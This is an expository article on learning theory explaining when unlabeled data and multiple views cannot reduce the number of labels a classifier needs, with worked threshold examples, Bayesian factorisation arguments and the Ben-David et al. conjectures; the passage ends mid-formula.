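# When unlabeled data and multiple views cannot help: impossibility results in semi-supervised and multi-view learning

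## Labels, inputs and views: the learning problems compared

In semi-supervised learning, an algorithm learns to sort inputs into classes from a small number of examples labeled with the correct class and a larger number of unlabeled ones. Multi-view learning usually has the same purpose, but each input comes with two or more separate descriptions, called views, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links pointing to it. Both are used because labels are expensive to obtain. For example, a radiologist has to read a scan to label it, while hospitals accumulate unlabeled scans as a matter of routine.

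Vladimir Vapnik began the theoretical study of unlabeled data in the late 1970s. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál argued that unlabeled inputs cannot much reduce the number of labels a learner needs without strong assumptions about how labels relate to inputs. Later theorems confirmed part of this claim and refuted another part.

### The set-up

In a simple example, the inputs are numbers on a line. Half are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have label 1, and the other half are spread evenly between 2 and 3 and have label 0.

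The input distribution, or marginal, usually written D, is the probability distribution of the inputs alone. Here it consists of the two clumps and the gap. The labelling rule gives the correct label for each input, or the probability of each label if the same input can occur with either. An unlabeled example is a draw from D and carries information only about D, which is the starting point for all the negative results.

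A hypothesis class H is a set of candidate classifiers that contains the true rule, or at least the best classifier against which the learner is judged. For the clumps, let H be the set of threshold classifiers, where the classifier with threshold t gives label 1 to every input up to t and label 0 to every input beyond it. The error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh random input. Any threshold in the gap has error zero, so this problem is realizable, meaning that some classifier in H makes no errors. In the agnostic setting, H may contain no such classifier, for example because a few inputs in the left clump might have label 0. The learner then only has to come within ε of the lowest error achievable in H.

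Label complexity is the number of labelled examples that a learner needs to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky sample. For example, a learner might set its threshold at the right-most input it has seen with label 1. Its error exceeds ε only if all m labelled examples miss the strip of probability ε just to the left of the true threshold, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 29 labels are enough, wherever the true threshold lies. A semi-supervised learner has two sample sizes, so *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) defines one function for labelled examples and another for unlabeled ones. Most impossibility results concern the number of labelled examples and allow any number of unlabeled inputs.

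The number of labels needed to learn a class H depends on its richness, which the VC dimension measures as the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot assign 0 to the left of two points and 1 to the right. Unions of up to d intervals have VC dimension 2d. In the realizable case, on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε labels suffice under every input distribution, a result that Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) recount in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*. In the agnostic case, ε² replaces ε.

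The same facts can be expressed as minimax rates. A minimax rate is how fast the best algorithm's error falls with sample size on the worst problem in a given family. For a class of finite VC dimension and m labelled examples, it is of order 1/m in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the excess error over the best classifier in H falls only at order 1/√m, which *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) calls the standard rate.

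### What each learner receives

| Learner | What it receives | Where its errors count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | Labelled examples | Fresh inputs from D |
| Semi-supervised | Labelled examples and unlabeled draws from D | Fresh inputs from D |
| Transductive | A pool of inputs, with labels for a random part of it | The rest of that pool |
| Multi-view | Labelled and unlabeled examples, each in two or more descriptions | Fresh inputs, in the same descriptions |
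| Idealised semi-supervised | Labelled examples and D itself | Fresh inputs from D |

Vapnik's transductive learner only has to label the inputs in its pool, so it doesn't need a rule for inputs outside it. In 2008, Ben-David and colleagues knew of no transductive guarantee strictly better than the supervised ones, and described Vapnik's bounds as almost identical to them, although the narrower task might be expected to require fewer labels.

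In the multi-view setting, every input in the picture also has a second number, on a second line with its own two clumps, and each number is a view. The usual multi-view assumption, as Mey and Loog state it, is that either view alone is enough to solve the problem. Unlabeled pairs show which positions on the two lines occur together, and a learner can look for two classifiers, one per line, that agree on those pairs. Co-training is the best-known method of this kind. The second view makes the input distribution more informative, but the pairs still contain no labels.

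The idealised semi-supervised learner knows the distribution D exactly, as if it had unlimited unlabeled data. It derives from the model in Benedek and Itai's *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991), where examples come from a fixed, known distribution. Benedek and Itai build a separate algorithm for each distribution, but Golovnev and colleagues point out that the whole family can equally be seen as one algorithm that takes D as an input. No such learner exists in practice. Ben-David and colleagues call the model "utopian" and use it because any limit on this learner also applies to all realistic ones.

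Suppose an ordinary semi-supervised learner succeeds with m labels and a million unlabeled inputs. The idealised learner can draw a million inputs from D by itself, run the ordinary learner on them together with the m labels, and copy the output. It then succeeds with m labels too. So if the idealised learner provably fails with m labels, every learner with finitely many unlabeled points fails as well. (The lower bound has to cover learners that make random draws of their own.)

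Positive results transfer less easily. A guarantee for the idealised learner applies to a real learner only once the real learner's unlabeled sample is large enough, and the size needed can depend on D. One difficulty, which Dughmi and Pour (2026) identify in *Relatively Smart*, is that a finite unlabeled sample may fail to distinguish D from another distribution on which the strategy suited to D does much worse.

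### What licenses one label per clump

Suppose the learner has two labelled examples from the picture, 0.3 with label 1 and 2.6 with label 0, and gives the whole left clump label 1 and the whole right clump label 0. This guess has error zero if the true threshold lies in the gap between the clumps. If the true threshold is 0.5 instead, the right half of the left clump has label 0, and the same guess has error 1/4. Both thresholds fit the two labelled examples, and D is the same in both cases, so even the idealised learner cannot tell which threshold is the true one.

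A learner cannot distinguish these two cases using inputs alone, however many it has, so the justification has to come from a premise about labels. The natural one is that inputs in the same clump share a label, a rough form of the cluster assumption. Where this holds, a learner that knows the clumps needs only one label from each. Labels for six random inputs cover both clumps with probability 31/32, and the error is then zero, whereas the right-most-point rule above needed 29 labels for an error of 0.1.

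If the premise states in advance that the label never changes between 0 and 1, nor between 2 and 3, a supervised learner can use it without any unlabeled inputs. Unlabeled data help here only when the premise relates the labels to D, whatever D turns out to be, for instance by stating that inputs in the same clump share a label, wherever the clumps are. Ben-David and colleagues also distinguish knowledge about the labels alone from knowledge about how the labels relate to the structure of the inputs, and they conclude that only the second kind leaves a case for semi-supervised learning.

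### Disagreement distance and covers

Even with no premise of that kind, the idealised learner can do something with D, namely measure how different two classifiers really are. The disagreement distance between g and h is the probability, under D, that they give an input different labels:

d(g, h) = Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn from D.

In the picture, the thresholds 0.5 and 1.5 disagree only on inputs between 0.5 and 1, a quarter of the total, so their distance is 0.25. The thresholds 1.2 and 1.8 are different classifiers, but their distance is 0 because no inputs fall between them. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, calls the distance a semi-metric because it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero between different classifiers. In the realizable case, the distance from a classifier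 to the true rule is its error.

An ε-cover is a subset of H such that every member of H lies within distance ε of some member of the subset. For the two clumps and ε = 0.1, the five thresholds 0.2, 0.6, 1.5, 2.4 and 2.8 form a cover. The learner can consider only these five, instead of the whole infinite class, and pick whichever makes the fewest mistakes on its labelled examples. This restriction raises the lowest achievable error by at most 0.1. Benedek and Itai proved that a class is learnable under a known D exactly when it has a finite ε-cover for every ε > 0. In the realizable case, the learner needs at most on the order of (log N + log(1/δ))/ε labels, where N is the size of an ε/2-cover.

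Knowing D can help a lot when N is small. Kulkarni gives the example of a class containing every finite, non-empty set of points in the unit interval, plus the whole interval, with D uniform. Every finite set has probability zero, so the finite sets are all at distance zero from one another and two classifiers cover the class. One label is enough to tell which of the two is right. A learner that ignores D and returns any classifier that fits its sample may return only the finite set of points it has seen. If the true classifier is the whole interval, that learner's error is 1.

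The clumps, however, do not make the cover smaller. If the same inputs were spread evenly over a single stretch with no gap, the smallest 0.1-cover of the thresholds would still have five members. For this class, the gap helps only with an added assumption about the labels.

### Does unlabeled data help?

The literature contains several negative answers to this question, and they do not mean the same thing.

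Unlabeled data sometimes helps. *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) summarises the field as finding substantial improvements on particular input distributions, but none in worst-case minimax rates when every distribution is possible. For instance, Golovnev and colleagues prove that for one simple class, knowing the input distribution can reduce the number of labeled examples needed by a factor that grows with the VC dimension.

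That it does not help in the worst case is true, but one has to ask what the worst case ranges over. Dughmi and Pour write ε_A(D, m) for the expected error of learner A after m labelled examples from D, under whichever labelling rule in H is worst for it. A supervised learner has to settle on A before it meets D, so its benchmark is

inf over A of sup over D of ε_A(D, m).

The idealised learner chooses A after seeing D, which swaps the order:

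sup over D of inf over A of ε_A(D, m).

The swapped quantity can never be larger. When D is arbitrary and H has finite VC dimension, the two agree up to a constant factor, because a hard D can be supported on a set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. The labels seen so far then give no information about the labels of the remaining inputs, and knowing where those inputs lie doesn't help. This result compares the learners only on their respective worst distributions, not on the others. *Distribution-free* results of this sort have drawn criticism for this. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls it a weakness of the framework that one artificial, "problematic" distribution is enough to establish a negative result.

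Ben-David and colleagues made the stronger conjecture that, for any fixed D, knowing D saves at most a constant factor in the worst case over labelling rules alone. They proved this only for some simple classes on the line, and only when D has a probability density. In this literature, "in the worst case" can refer to either of the two comparisons, so readers should check which one is meant.

The remaining version of the claim is that unlabeled data helps only under an assumption. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) says that without some information about the labels in the inputs, semi-supervised learners are "no better than ones that discard the unlabeled data altogether". This is right, up to constant factors, for guarantees that hold for every input distribution. It is too strong as a general statement, because the helpful assumption may restrict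 which input distributions can occur and still allow any labelling rule in H. Mey and Loog add that error is an average over inputs, so it depends on D even when the labelling rule is unrelated to D, and modest gains may therefore be possible with no assumption about labels.

An assumption can also be wrong, and then the unlabeled data do harm. With the true threshold at 0.5, a learner that assigns one label to each clump has an error of at least 1/4, however many labeled and unlabeled examples it collects. With 29 labels, the plain supervised rule gets within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time.

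## Independence between labels and inputs

The simplest impossibility argument is that, under three premises, unlabeled inputs should not change a learner's beliefs about the labelling rule, however many it sees. Seeger (2002) gives the argument in a few lines of probability in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*.

Suppose that a parameter μ fixes the input distribution and a parameter θ fixes the labelling rule. The probability of an input x together with its label y is then

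p(x, y | θ, μ) = p(x | μ) · p(y | x, θ).

For the two clumps on the line, μ records where the clumps lie and θ is the threshold. The premises are these:

- The parameters are separate. Nothing in θ affects which inputs occur, and nothing in μ affects the label of a given input.
- The learner's prior treats them as independent, p(θ, μ) = p(θ) p(μ). Finding out where the clumps lie would not change its opinion about the threshold.
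- The learner only wants p(y | x, θ), the probability of each label at a given input, and some value of θ gets this right.

Write L for the labelled examples and U for the unlabeled inputs. The probability of all the data is

p(L, U | θ, μ) = p(labels in L | inputs in L, θ) · p(inputs in L and U | μ).

The unlabeled inputs appear only in the factor that does not contain θ. Multiplying by the prior gives a function of θ alone times a function of μ alone. Integrating over μ turns the latter into a constant, which leaves

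p(θ | L, U) = p(θ | L).

The result also holds for an idealised learner that knows μ itself, since p(θ | L, μ) = p(θ | L).

For example, suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior on thresholds between 0 and 3 and receives two labeled inputs, 0.3 with label 1 and 2.6 with label 0. Every threshold from 0.3 to 2.6 is now equally likely, so the threshold has a 43% probability of falling in the gap between the clumps, from 1 to 2. A million unlabeled inputs would show where the gap is but would not change that probability. Raising it would require a prior that favors thresholds in gaps, and such a prior would not be independent of the input distribution.

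A related result does without priors. Oles and Zhang (2000), in *A probability analysis on the value of unlabeled data for classification problems*, worked with Fisher information, as Mey and Loog recount. Fisher information measures how sharply data pin down a parameter: in large samples, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is about one divided by it. Labelled and unlabeled examples each contribute a share, and the shares add up. An unlabeled input contributes only through the way p(x) changes as the parameter changes, so if p(x) does not contain θ, its share is zero. (Mey and Loog attach the zero to the model in which p(x) does contain the parameter, which must be a slip.)

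### When every labelling is possible

In a simple example, there are ten equally likely inputs, and a separate fair coin flip fixes the label of each one for good. The learner sees the labels of four distinct inputs. Of the 1,024 possible labellings, 64 fit those four labels, and all 64 are equally likely. At each of the other six inputs, half of the 64 give label 1 and half give label 0, so any guess there is wrong with probability 1/2. A learner that repeats the four labels it has seen therefore has an expected error of 6/10 × 1/2 = 0.3, and one that contradicts any of them does worse. The learner can use unlabeled inputs to find out that there are ten inputs and that they are equally common, but its expected error would still be 0.3 if it knew this from the start.

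Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, use the same step to prove lower bounds for a learner that sees the whole pool of inputs. If no copy of an input occurs in the labelled sample, the learner's guess is independent of that input's label, so it is as accurate as a coin flip. The random labels are used only to show that hard cases exist. Since 0.3 is an average over labellings, for every learner there is at least one fixed labelling with an expected error of 0.3 or more.

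Golovnev and colleagues prove a theorem for the class H of all possible labellings of a finite set of inputs, under any distribution D. Let A be a supervised learner that reproduces the labels in its sample and guesses arbitrarily elsewhere, and let B be any learner that knows D. If B reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ from m labels, whatever the labelling rule, then A reaches error 2ε with probability at least 1 − 2δ from the same number of labels. Knowing D therefore improves ε and δ by at most a factor of two each. This holds for every D separately, which is much stronger than a statement about the worst D.

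The proof uses the missing mass Z, the probability under D of the inputs that do not occur in the labelled sample. In the ten-point case, Z is 0.6. Learner A can err only on the missing inputs, so its error is at most Z. For B, any labelling can be paired with a second one that flips every label outside the sample. B receives the same labelled sample under both labellings, so it returns the same classifier. At each missing input, this classifier is wrong under exactly one of the two labellings, so its two errors add up to at least Z. If Z is at least 2ε, B's error is at least ε under at least one of the labellings.

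If the labelling is chosen at random, the original and its flipped version are equally likely, so whenever Z is at least 2ε, B has error at least ε with probability at least 1/2. B's chance of failing on its worst labelling is therefore at least half the chance that Z reaches 2ε. A's chance of missing its looser target is at most the chance that Z reaches 2ε, and these two bounds together prove the theorem.

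The result depends on H containing every function. It fails for the class of projections, in which each classifier copies one coordinate of the input. Golovnev and colleagues conclude that the VC dimension alone does not determine the gap.

With noisy labels, unlabeled data can fail to improve the learning rate even when the labels are free to vary only in a small region of the inputs. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, consider two classifiers that disagree on such a region. Inside it, labels are almost fair coin flips, with a slight tilt towards 1 in one version of the problem and towards 0 in the other. Both versions have the same input distribution, so a learner can distinguish them only by their labels. If the tilt is of order 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of labelled examples, no test can do this reliably, and the wrong choice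 leads to an excess error of order 1/√ℓ. Under a mild condition on how the two classifiers disagree, this keeps the minimax rate for any class of finite VC dimension at the usual 1/√ℓ, even for a learner that knows D.

### Models that start from the label

The premise of separate parameters fails for generative models, which describe the label first and then the inputs that go with it. Suppose a clinic knows that 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a cough, but does not know the share π of its patients who are ill. The label is "ill" or "healthy" and the input is whether the patient coughs. The probability of a cough is

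0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π.

If 31% of a large group of undiagnosed patients cough, π must be 0.3, and a coughing patient is ill with probability 0.24/0.31, or 77%. If 45% cough, π is 0.5 and the probability rises to 89%. The clinic has learned its labelling rule without any diagnoses, because π appears in both the input distribution and the rule.

At π = 0.3, a diagnosed patient contributes 1/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.8, units of Fisher information about π, and an undiagnosed patient contributes 0.7²/(0.31 × 0.69), or about 2.3. Two undiagnosed patients therefore contribute nearly as much as one diagnosed patient. With separate parameters, an undiagnosed patient would contribute no information about π.

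All of this relies on the two cough rates. Suppose that 30% of healthy patients cough, not 10%, and that π is 0.3. Then 45% of patients cough, the clinic infers that half of them are ill, and it gives a coughing patient an 89% chance of illness when the true figure is 53%. More undiagnosed patients would only make it surer of the wrong answer. Seeger describes a common way of fitting such models to unlabeled data, in which an algorithm alternates between filling in the missing labels and refitting the model, as "somewhat dangerous", partly because it requires a model of the inputs in each class. (Mixtures of Gaussian distributions are the standard case.)

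Hansen (2009), as summarised by Mey and Loog, sorts a model's parameters into those that affect only the labelling rule, those that affect only the input distribution, and those that affect both. If no parameter affects both, the learner can discard the unlabeled data.

The test depends on how one writes the model. The clinic could describe its patients by the overall cough rate and the two probabilities of illness, with and without a cough. No parameter would then appear twice, but the three numbers still could not vary independently, because a cough rate of 31% goes with a 77% probability of illness given a cough, and a rate of 45% goes with 89%. Sharing a parameter and using a prior that ties two parameters together are often the same assumption in different notation.

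### Priors that link the rule to the inputs

Seeger's own remedy keeps θ and μ separate but replaces the independent prior with a conditional prior p(θ | μ), so that learning about the inputs changes the learner's beliefs about the labelling rule. The cluster assumption can be expressed as such a prior, with more probability on thresholds that fall in gaps in the input distribution. Seeger also counts co-training as an important example. However, the learner now has to model the input distribution, which it could otherwise ignore. Seeger adds that the prior must be tight enough to affect predictions but not so tight that it biases them.

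Göpfert and colleagues construct an extreme case with only two inputs, which have probabilities 1/2 + β and 1/2 − β. The more common input has label 1 with probability 1/2 + α, and the rarer one has label 1 with probability 1/2 − α, where α and β are positive. The learner does not know in advance which input is more common. D determines the best labelling, so the idealised learner has zero excess error with no labels, whereas a supervised learner's excess error falls only at order 1/√ℓ.

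A real semi-supervised learner does not have this advantage. If β is 0.001, finding out which input is more common takes on the order of a million draws, and a smaller β requires more. A wrong guess increases the error by 2α, however small β is. Göpfert and colleagues prove that no amount of unlabeled data fixed in advance as a function of ℓ improves the minimax rate here.

They then fix the example by setting α equal to β. When the more common input is hard to identify, a wrong guess now adds little error. A learner that ignores labels and gives label 1 to whichever input it has seen more often achieves excess error of order 1/√(ℓ + u), where u is the number of unlabeled inputs. With u = ℓ², this is of order 1/ℓ, compared with 1/√ℓ for the best supervised learner. Göpfert and colleagues call the example artificial, which is fair because the learner no longer needs labels.

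### Causes and effects

Whether an independent prior is reasonable may depend on what causes what. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) assume that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect carry no information about each other. Under this assumption, knowing how common each cause is tells one nothing about what the cause does. The cause and effect themselves can still be statistically dependent, as prediction requires.

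In *causal* learning, the input is the cause and the label is the effect, as when a doctor predicts lung disease from a patient's exposure to dust. The input distribution p(x) describes how much dust people breathe, and p(y | x) describes how likely disease is at each level of exposure. Surveying dust levels in a thousand more workplaces would not change the estimate of harm from a given level. The factorisation argument applies directly to this case.

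In *anticausal* learning the label causes the inputs, as when a doctor infers an illness from a cough. The independent distributions are now p(y), how common the illness is, and p(x | y), how likely it is to produce each symptom. Both p(x) and p(y | x) depend on these two distributions, so they generally share information. Mey and Loog suggest that medical features can often be separated into causes and effects of the label, because some contribute to an illness and others are its symptoms. They cite a method by von Kügelgen and colleagues (2019) that uses unlabeled data only for features that are effects of the label.

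The negative half of this view is that semi-supervised learning is impossible for any pair of p(x) and p(y | x) that share no information. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz describe this as a conjecture. It differs from the conjecture of Ben-David and colleagues, in which someone may pick a bad labelling rule for each input distribution. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz say their own lower bounds settle neither conjecture.

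Unlabeled data may be worthless even if the label causes the input and the causal pieces are independent. Suppose the clinic no longer knows the two cough rates and puts a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on each. Its prior for the share π of ill patients has density 6π(1 − π), and all three quantities are independent. Together, these priors make every division of the patients into the four groups (ill or healthy, with or without a cough) equally likely, so the joint prior is symmetric between illness and coughing. Since the share of ill patients is independent of the two cough rates, the share of coughing patients must be independent of the two probabilities of illness, with and without a cough. The clinic therefore learns nothing about its labelling rule by counting coughs among undiagnosed patients. It could learn from them earlier because it knew the two cough rates, which the causal direction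 alone does not provide.

The causal direction is also not always clear. A tumour affects how a scan looks, so predicting the tumour from the scan is anticausal. But if the target is the radiologist's written verdict, the prediction is causal, because the scan leads to the verdict. A good radiologist's verdicts closely match the tumours, so it would be odd if unlabeled scans helped to predict one but not the other. In cases like this, the causal diagram gives a reason to suspect independence but does not prove it.

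### When the conditional probability is not all that matters

Göpfert and colleagues point out that Seeger's result is about estimating the parameters of the labelling rule, and that unlabeled data may still help find a classifier with low error. They cite Kääriäinen (2005) on choosing the most representative of several classifiers that all fit the labelled sample.

In the threshold example, any threshold between the labeled points 0.3 and 2.6 fits the labels. If the learner picks 0.3, its error could be as high as 0.65, because that share of inputs lies between the two points. A learner that knows D can pick 0.95, which splits that share in half, so its error cannot exceed 0.325, even though it assumes nothing about where the true threshold lies.

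The factorisation argument does not apply to this learner because it has no prior on θ. With a prior, it would give each input the label that is more probable under the posterior, and that choice does not depend on D. Worst-case guarantees usually allow every input distribution in one set to occur with every labelling rule in another, which Göpfert and colleagues call a "product assumption". This is not the same as an independent prior, because the guarantee must also hold when each rule is paired with a particular distribution. Golovnev and colleagues use such a pairing in the lower bound for projections, where a single random index determines both the rule and the distribution.

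The input distribution D also matters if the model is misspecified, meaning that no value of θ gives the right probability at every input. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common, and label 1 has probability 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second. Suppose also that the model's only parameter, θ, is a single probability of label 1 for all inputs. Under squared or logarithmic loss, the best θ is the average, 0.5. If the first kind made up 70% of inputs, the best θ would be 0.66, even though p(y | x) would be unchanged.

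A learner can use this by reweighting its labeled examples. If it has ten and by chance seven are of the first kind, the plain average of their labels will be around 0.66. The learner can tell from unlabeled data that the two kinds are equally common, so it gives each example of the first kind a weight of 5/7 and each of the second kind 5/3, which makes the two kinds count equally. The weighted average will be around 0.5.

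When the number of labels n is large, the variance of the plain average is 0.25/n and that of the weighted average is about 0.09/n. With 100 labels, weighting reduces the typical error in the parameter from 0.05 to 0.03, and the plain average would need about 280 labels to match that. The difference in variance, 0.16/n, arises entirely because the labeled sample may, by chance, contain too many inputs of one kind. Unlabeled inputs remove that source of error.

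Sokolovska, Cappé and Yvon (2008) analysed semi-supervised estimation of this type for models that specify only p(y | x). In the two-kind example, the gain disappears if the model is correct, that is, if label 1 has the same probability for both kinds. An excess of one kind would then not shift the average, and uneven weights would only add a little noise. The gain also disappears if the model has a separate parameter for each kind of input, because the share of each kind then does not affect the best parameter values.

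## Worst-case label requirements when the input distribution is known

In the threshold example, a learner that knows the input distribution D can pick 0.95 instead of 0.3 and halve its largest possible error. How many labels this kind of knowledge saves is a separate question, which Ben-David and colleagues answered, up to a constant factor, for simple classes on the line. For each D, they count the labels that the idealised learner and a supervised learner need, each under the labelling rule that is worst for it. Neither learner may assume anything about how labels relate to D. (Their examples with Gaussian mixtures and their claim about "compatible" classifiers concern learners that do.)

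### Stretching the line

Ben-David and colleagues call their main tool the rescaling trick. It stretches the line of inputs where they are dense and shrinks it where they are sparse, until they lie evenly between 0 and 1. Each input x moves to F(x), the share of inputs at or below x, and a threshold at t moves to F(t). Inputs to the left of the threshold stay to its left, so every label stays the same. The error of a guess also stays the same, because the share of inputs between two thresholds does not change.

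In the two-clump picture, the left clump now runs from 0 to 0.5 and the right clump from 0.5 to 1. The gap between them contains no inputs, so it shrinks to the point 0.5. The labelled inputs 0.3 and 2.6 move to 0.15 and 0.8.

Suppose that some learner A does well on uniform inputs. A learner that knows D can stretch its labelled examples, run A on them and translate A's threshold back. It then needs no more labels under D than A needs under the uniform distribution. The translation also works in reverse: a learner B that does well on the clumps can handle uniform inputs if someone first squeezes those inputs into clumps. So a learner that knows D needs exactly as many labels, in the worst case over thresholds, under one continuous distribution as under any other. ("Continuous" means here that D has a density. The proof treats F as invertible, which it isn't over a gap, but a gap has probability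 zero and the argument still works.)

Clear clusters in the inputs do not by themselves reduce the number of labels needed, because a worst-case guarantee must also cover thresholds that split a cluster.

The trick works only for classes that stretching leaves unchanged. Thresholds and unions of up to d intervals qualify, because a stretched interval is still an interval, but the class of intervals of length exactly 1 does not. The trick also fails when single inputs have positive probability, because stretching cannot spread out a single point. For example, if all inputs are identical, one label is enough, and Golovnev and colleagues point out that a supervised learner also needs only one.

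### Thresholds with correct labels

For thresholds, we now only need to study uniform inputs between 0 and 1. In the realizable case, the supervised learner can use the right-most-point rule. With m labels, this rule fails with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm), so ln(1/δ)/ε labels are enough under every D.

To show how many labels a learner needs even when it knows D, Ben-David and colleagues choose the true threshold uniformly at random. The m labelled inputs divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m + 1 pieces. From the labels, the learner can tell which piece contains the threshold, but not where in that piece it lies. The learner's error is below ε only if the threshold it names is within ε of the true one, so it succeeds for true thresholds covering a length of at most 2ε. On a piece of length g, it therefore fails for thresholds covering a length of at least g − 2ε. The sum of g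 − 2ε over all pieces longer than 2ε has an expected value of exactly (1 − 2ε)^(m+1). The learner's probability of failure, averaged over thresholds, is at least this value, so for every learner there is some threshold on which it fails with at least this probability.

The table gives the bounds for ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05 (an error of at most 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence).

| Learner | Bound on the number of labels | Labels |
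| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, right-most-point rule | ln(1/δ)/ε are enough | 5,992 |
| Knows D, midpoint rule | (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε) are enough | 3,689 |
| Knows D, any rule | about (ln(1/δ) − ln 2)/(2.01ε) are necessary | 2,291 |

The lower bound applies only for ε below 0.001. The constant 2.01 simplifies the exact formula, which contains −ln(1 − 2ε), a quantity slightly larger than 2ε. Any constant above 2 would work for small enough ε.

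As δ shrinks, the ln 2 terms become negligible and the ratio of the supervised bound to the other bound approaches 2. At δ = 0.05 they still matter, and the ratio is about 2.6 (5,992 to 2,291). Most of the excess over 2 comes from a rounding step in which Ben-David and colleagues replace (1 − 2ε)^(m+1) with half of (1 − 2ε)^m. With the exact expression, a learner that knows D needs at least 2,994 labels, so knowing D can save at most about half of the 5,992.

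### Kääriäinen's midpoint rule

The rule in the middle row of the table comes from *Generalization Error Bounds Using Unlabeled Data* (Kääriäinen, 2005). The learner collects all the classifiers in H that fit its labels and uses D to measure how much each pair disagrees. It then returns the one whose largest disagreement with the others is smallest. For thresholds, this is the point that splits the inputs between the right-most 1 and the left-most 0 into two equally likely halves. After stretching, it is the midpoint. In the example, the midpoint of 0.15 and 0.8 is 0.475, which is 0.95 on the original scale.

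This halves the number of labels because the distances on either side of the true threshold partly cancel. Let a be the share of inputs between the threshold and the nearest labelled example on its left, and b the corresponding share on its right. The right-most-point rule has error a, while the midpoint rule has error |a − b|/2.

With many labels, and with the threshold away from the ends of the line, a and b behave like independent, memoryless waiting times. If you move outwards from the threshold on both sides at the same speed, then when you meet the nearer example, the remaining distance to the other one has the same distribution as a. That remaining distance is |a − b|, so the midpoint rule's error, |a − b|/2, is distributed like half the error of the right-most-point rule. To bring its error below ε, the midpoint rule only needs |a − b| below 2ε, which takes half as many labels as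 the right-most-point rule needs.

The extra ln 2 in the midpoint bound covers true thresholds near an end of the line, where one side may have no examples. For thresholds well away from the ends, the integrals Ben-David and colleagues compute give a failure probability close to (1 − 2ε)^m, so about 2,995 labels are enough.

A supervised learner cannot use the rule directly because it does not know where the inputs between its two nearest examples lie. Kääriäinen estimates the disagreements from unlabeled data and proves optimality guarantees when there are many unlabeled examples. He concedes that the method is of little practical use because it covers only the realizable case.

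These results show that knowing D saves at most about half of the labels, but leave open whether it saves any, because the supervised figure of 5,992 is only an upper bound. Ben-David and colleagues know of no supervised learner that asymptotically beats ln(1/δ)/ε by a constant factor, and they conjecture, without proof, that none can do better than ln(1/δ)/ε. They report that one attempt, which chooses at random between the right-most 1 and the left-most 0, still falls short of the midpoint rule.

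### Noisy labels and biased coins

In the agnostic case, the lower bound comes from a problem about coins. Someone picks one of two coins, which land heads with probability 1/2 + γ and 1/2 − γ, and you have to say which coin it is after m flips. By a standard result that Ben-David and colleagues take from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook, being wrong with probability at most δ requires at least

(1/(4γ²) − 1) · ln(1/(8δ))

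flips. For δ = 0.05, coins with a 55% and a 45% chance of heads require at least 91 flips. If the chances are 52.5% and 47.5%, the minimum rises to 366. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of flips.

To turn this into a learning problem, let every input have label 1 with the same probability, either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The best threshold classifier gives every input label 1 in the first case and label 0 in the second. A learner whose answer is closer to the wrong classifier has an excess error of at least ε. Each labelled example is one flip of the coin, and its position on the line is irrelevant, so knowing D doesn't help. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a learner that knows D needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² labels. The same order of labels is enough for a supervised learner that picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes on its sample.

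For unions of up to d intervals, they cut the line from 0 to 1 into 2d equal blocks. Any choice of blocks forms at most d separate intervals, because there are most intervals when every other block is chosen. So the class can label the 2d blocks in every possible way, and each block can have its own coin, biased one way or the other. A labelled example is a flip of only one of the coins. With m labels there are about m/(2d) flips per coin, while each coin needs on the order of 1/ε² flips. The label requirement is therefore of order

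(2d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

and again supervised learners match it up to a constant. This constant may be far from 2. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the proof rules out success with 625 labels or fewer (for δ below 1/64), but the true requirement could be many times higher.

The same theorem applies beyond the real line. It requires only b separate regions, each containing a fraction 1/b of the inputs, that H can label in every combination, and two classifiers in H that disagree almost everywhere. Under such a D, a learner needs on the order of (b + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels even if it knows D. When b is close to the VC dimension, knowing D can reduce the number of labels needed by no more than a constant factor. The theorem does not rule out a large saving when D allows only a few such regions.

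Gentile and Helmbold (1998) had already studied unions of intervals under a fixed distribution, with labels flipped at a constant rate. Their lower bound is also of order 2d/ε² when the flipping rate is just below one half. They used information theory, whereas Ben-David and colleagues averaged over the possible patterns of biased coins.

### The two conjectures

Ben-David and colleagues expected the same pattern for all classes and all input distributions. To state their conjectures, let m(A, H, P, ε, δ) be the smallest number of labelled examples from P that learner A needs to get within ε of the lowest error in H with probability greater than 1 − δ. Let D_h be the distribution whose inputs are drawn from D and labelled by the classifier h.

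**Realizable conjecture.** For every hypothesis class H there are a constant c ≥ 1 and a supervised learner A with the following property. For every distribution D and every semi-supervised learner B,

sup over h in H of m(A, H, D_h, ε, δ) ≤ c · sup over h in H of m(B, H, D_h, ε, δ)

for all ε and δ that are small enough, say below 1/c.

**Agnostic conjecture.** For every hypothesis class H there are a constant c ≥ 1 and a supervised learner A such that, for every D and every semi-supervised learner B,

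sup over P in Ext(D) of m(A, H, P, ε, δ) ≤ c · sup over P in Ext(D) of m(B, H, P, ε, δ),

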